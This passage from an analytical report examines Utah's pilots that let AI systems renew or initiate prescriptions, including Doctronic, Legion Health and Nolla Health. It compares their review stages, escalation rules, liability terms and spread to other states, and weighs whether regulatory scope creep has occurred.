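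Doctronic and Utah officials have been open about the possibility of expanding AI's role. Doctronic's founders said in January that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. In July, AP News reported that Oskowitz also wanted the AI to order tests and analyze the results. When the Utah Department of Commerce announced AI renewals, it called them "an emerging model that could reshape access to care". The department's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has so far kept controlled drugs, emergency care and unstable patients out of the pilots, but it also wrote that "nothing is excluded forever" and that it demands more evidence as the risk rises.

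### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

Utah made its next prescribing agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that combines clinicians with AI. The state had made the agreement public by 23 April, when Drug Topics cited it. Doctronic's pilot had been live for about four months by then.

Legion's AI may renew existing prescriptions for stable patients, mostly for common anxiety and depression drugs. It cannot diagnose, start a drug or change a dose, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. The office also ruled out antipsychotics, which are not controlled substances, so this limit goes beyond the one in Doctronic's contract.

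The drug list is narrower than Doctronic's, but some patients may be in more danger. The AI must escalate any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which is far too slow for someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts. The state's summary, however, describes the handover as immediate.

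Legion's review stages resemble Doctronic's, with 250 requests checked beforehand, 1,000 checked afterwards and then a random monthly sample. Unlike Doctronic, Legion must also reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians to advance.

The mania check would also have been useful for patients taking sertraline in the older pilot, but the May memorandum contained no similar proposal for them. If Utah learned something while drafting Legion's terms, it doesn't seem to have applied it to Doctronic.

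### The October pilots

AI prescribing in Utah expanded beyond renewals on 5 October, when Nolla Health (the trading name of Magic Health) began offering an AI that examines patients with acne and prescribes a first treatment.

A patient pays $4.99 a month, gives a medical history and uploads photos of their face taken in different lighting. The AI scores the severity of the acne and chooses from eight approved topical drugs, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). It can select only treatments that clinicians have approved in advance. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients check in weekly and those who don't improve move to a clinician.

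The AI must refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne or a known contraindication. One of the permitted drugs is clindamycin, an antibiotic. Doctronic's founders had named antibiotics as a next step, and nine months later another company's AI could start patients on one, though only as a skin treatment.

Accounts of the human review differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a first stage in which two independent Utah physicians approve every prescription. To advance, the company must show at least 95 percent agreement and no missed "hard stops" across "hundreds of cases". Hard stops are the points where the AI must refuse or escalate. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them, and they later check at least 10 percent each month. TechSpot reported that the first stage covered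 100 prescriptions and the second covered 400 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported 500 patients and daily reviews for the second stage.

A first stage of 100 patients cannot produce hundreds of cases unless most of them get several prescriptions. Either the office was describing a general rule, or Nolla will spend longer under full review than the press reports suggest.

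Nolla started with evidence closer to its task than Doctronic had. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, and ASCO AI in Oncology reported the company's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96 percent of the system's treatment recommendations. Both figures come from the company, and the second measures only agreement with clinicians. But they concern acne, while Doctronic's main study covered urgent care visits rather than prescription renewals.

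Utah announced two other pilots at the same time. August AI, a health companion app, will renew routine prescriptions. Expect Fitness will assess women online and design pelvic floor exercises for them. Neither had begun by 8 October. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review.

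| Pilot | What the AI may do | Main limits | Review at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | About 190 drugs, none controlled | A physician approves every renewal |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | Stable patients, no antipsychotics or controlled drugs | A clinician reviews the first 250 requests |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | No new drugs or dose changes, none controlled | A physician reviews every renewal |
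| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and start treatment | Adults with mild to moderate acne, eight skin treatments | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| Expect Fitness | Screen symptoms and plan pelvic floor therapy | Adult women, exercises and related care | Direct human oversight |

Utah's two best-known health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also joined the state's program. The office signed contracts with them and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Joining doesn't mean either system lets AI prescribe. Their involvement could improve the evidence, since they hold the patient records that Doctronic lacks. It could also make the program harder to stop, because more institutions would have a stake in it.

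Outside auditors will check the companies' results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, requires the company to remove patients' identities from individual data before sharing it for outside validation. Auditors could still judge whether the AI followed its rules, but they would struggle to find out whether a patient later went to hospital. That hardly matters for acne creams, though the same clause in a contract covering blood thinners would hide hospital admissions, the most important outcome.

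### Where Doctronic's own pilot stands

Doctronic's contract still covers only renewals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has tightened it by removing two drugs from the formulary. One was flecainide, the heart rhythm drug that the May memorandum had singled out. The other was butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming and is found in some headache pills.

The new rule for leaving Phase One matters more, because it requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Under the old count, the renewals completed by the end of September would have qualified the whole formulary for Phase Two, although the office would still have had to approve the move.

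The pilot was still in Phase One in August, and there has been no public report of it advancing since. At the current pace, most drug groups will take years to qualify to leave Phase One. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 70 renewals a month. If the groups match the formulary's nine classes, they need 2,250 renewals in total, which would take almost three years even if renewals were spread evenly across the classes. State law allows an initial 12-month term and at most two 12-month extensions. Unless use rises sharply, Doctronic would therefore reach the legal limit, in October 2028, at about the time its last drugs left Phase One.

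It isn't clear whether the pilot has been extended. Its 12-month term ended around 24 October. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that any continuation "is a decision this office has to make" and would not happen automatically. The office was still describing continuation that way as the term ended, and by early December Utah had not publicly recorded a decision.

If the agreement has lapsed, the ordinary licensing rules apply to Doctronic again. The practical effect might be small, since a physician was already authorizing every renewal. The company could probably offer something similar as a telehealth clinic whose AI prepares each request for a doctor, provided it met the telehealth rules that Utah had relaxed. But it would lose the route to Phases Two and Three.

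### Other states and Congress

One of Doctronic's founders expected about a dozen more states to follow in 2026. By July, AP News had named two other states that were waiving rules for AI, Texas and Wyoming, but it didn't report that either had let an AI renew prescriptions.

Texas is also weak evidence that states are copying Utah's pilot, because it passed its sandbox law in 2025, before Doctronic's service began. Federal pressure gives states another reason to choose waivers. The federal government has set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and JD Supra suggested that the Utah and Texas programs may satisfy the government's call for "minimally burdensome" oversight. A state could therefore adopt a sandbox without any interest in prescriptions.

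Some lawmakers want to go further than a sandbox. The Cicero Institute's template would have states license AI medical services, and AP News reported that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to do so. Unlike a waiver, which expires unless renewed, a license could last indefinitely. Iowa and Idaho normally hold their next sessions in January 2027, and any bill that failed this year would have to start again.

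A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025, a year before Utah's announcement, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

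The bill is stricter than Utah's arrangement in one respect. It would allow an AI to prescribe only if the state had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the product. Utah has given the state authorization. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the same unanswered question about FDA review.

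The pilot's influence outside Utah is still hard to show. Eric Bressman told AP News that "we have crossed a threshold", and other states can now point to an AI that has renewed prescriptions under a state's authority. But the Texas law and the federal bill both predate the pilot.

### Two readings of Utah's record

The argument that scope creep has occurred within Utah is that the state approved more pilots before it knew whether Doctronic's worked. It approved Legion when, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged, it had no robust evidence that Doctronic's pilot helped anyone. It approved three more pilots in October without published results on adherence or cost. Zach Boyd called Nolla's pilot "a significant step forward" in access to care as it was starting. August AI is the clearest example, because it will do much the same job as Doctronic before anyone knows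 whether Doctronic's approach is worthwhile.

The state can fairly defend going ahead with Nolla's acne pilot before it had Doctronic's results. It could learn little about acne creams from data on heart drugs, so waiting would have delayed the pilot without making it safer. This defense is weaker for August AI, which is also a renewal service, although the state could at least compare it with Doctronic.

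The contracts support a more favorable reading. Doctronic launched with terms that disclaimed malpractice liability, and the state asked for changes months later. Nolla had to submit its terms for review before launch, and its contract forbids any clause that would "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" liability for harm its AI causes. The state now requires companies to carry insurance against AI errors or set aside their own money to cover them. In the acne pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns every prescription to human review.

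Other changes address specific complaints. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out that there were no plans to evaluate the pilot independently or share the findings publicly, and Utah has since started on both. The Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic from the news, but it now has an AI working group that sees proposals before approval. The timing of the pilot period also improved. Doctronic's 12 months began when the last official signed, nearly two months before patients could use the service, while Nolla's began on the day it opened.

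Not all of the terms have become stricter. Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians to advance, while Legion needs 98 percent. Nolla's first stage also appears to cover only 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic's and Legion's. Lower requirements may be reasonable for drugs whose main side effects are dry or irritated skin, but Nolla's AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment, which the state says carries "higher clinical responsibility".

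On balance, scrutiny has risen with each extension so far, so the strict version of the critics' prediction has not come true. But Utah learned mostly from its critics. The licensing board, Mello and other outsiders found the gaps by reading the contract, the drug list and the terms of service. The pilot's own results influenced the later agreements much less. If scrutiny depends on outsiders paying attention, it could fade as AI prescribing becomes ordinary, which is when scope creep would begin.

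Utah could also make the permission permanent before better results are available. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft law for the 2027 session would hold a company accountable as a health care provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. Those protections are stronger than the ones Doctronic's patients had in January. But unlike a pilot, which ends unless the state decides to continue it, a statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it.

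The office's decision on Doctronic's extension would help show which reading is right, if the office explains what evidence justified the extension or why it refused. The outcomes of the roughly 40 proposals that Utah asked the licensing board to help evaluate would also help. Three approvals by October could mean that the office is selective, or only that it hasn't reached the others yet. A third sign would be whether Utah applies its newer terms to the older pilot. Doctronic's current terms cap its liability at the limits of its insurance, and Nolla's contract would probably forbid such a cap.

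Nolla may provide the best test. Fadul told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from age 13, that the company is exploring birth control, and that he sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and flu. Some birth control pills raise the risk of blood clots, and doctors usually treat urinary infections with oral antibiotics, so good results with acne creams would provide almost no evidence about either. The office's rule that evidence must rise with risk would require new evidence for each use. If the office instead accepts the acne results as proof that the system works, the critics will have been right about scope creep.
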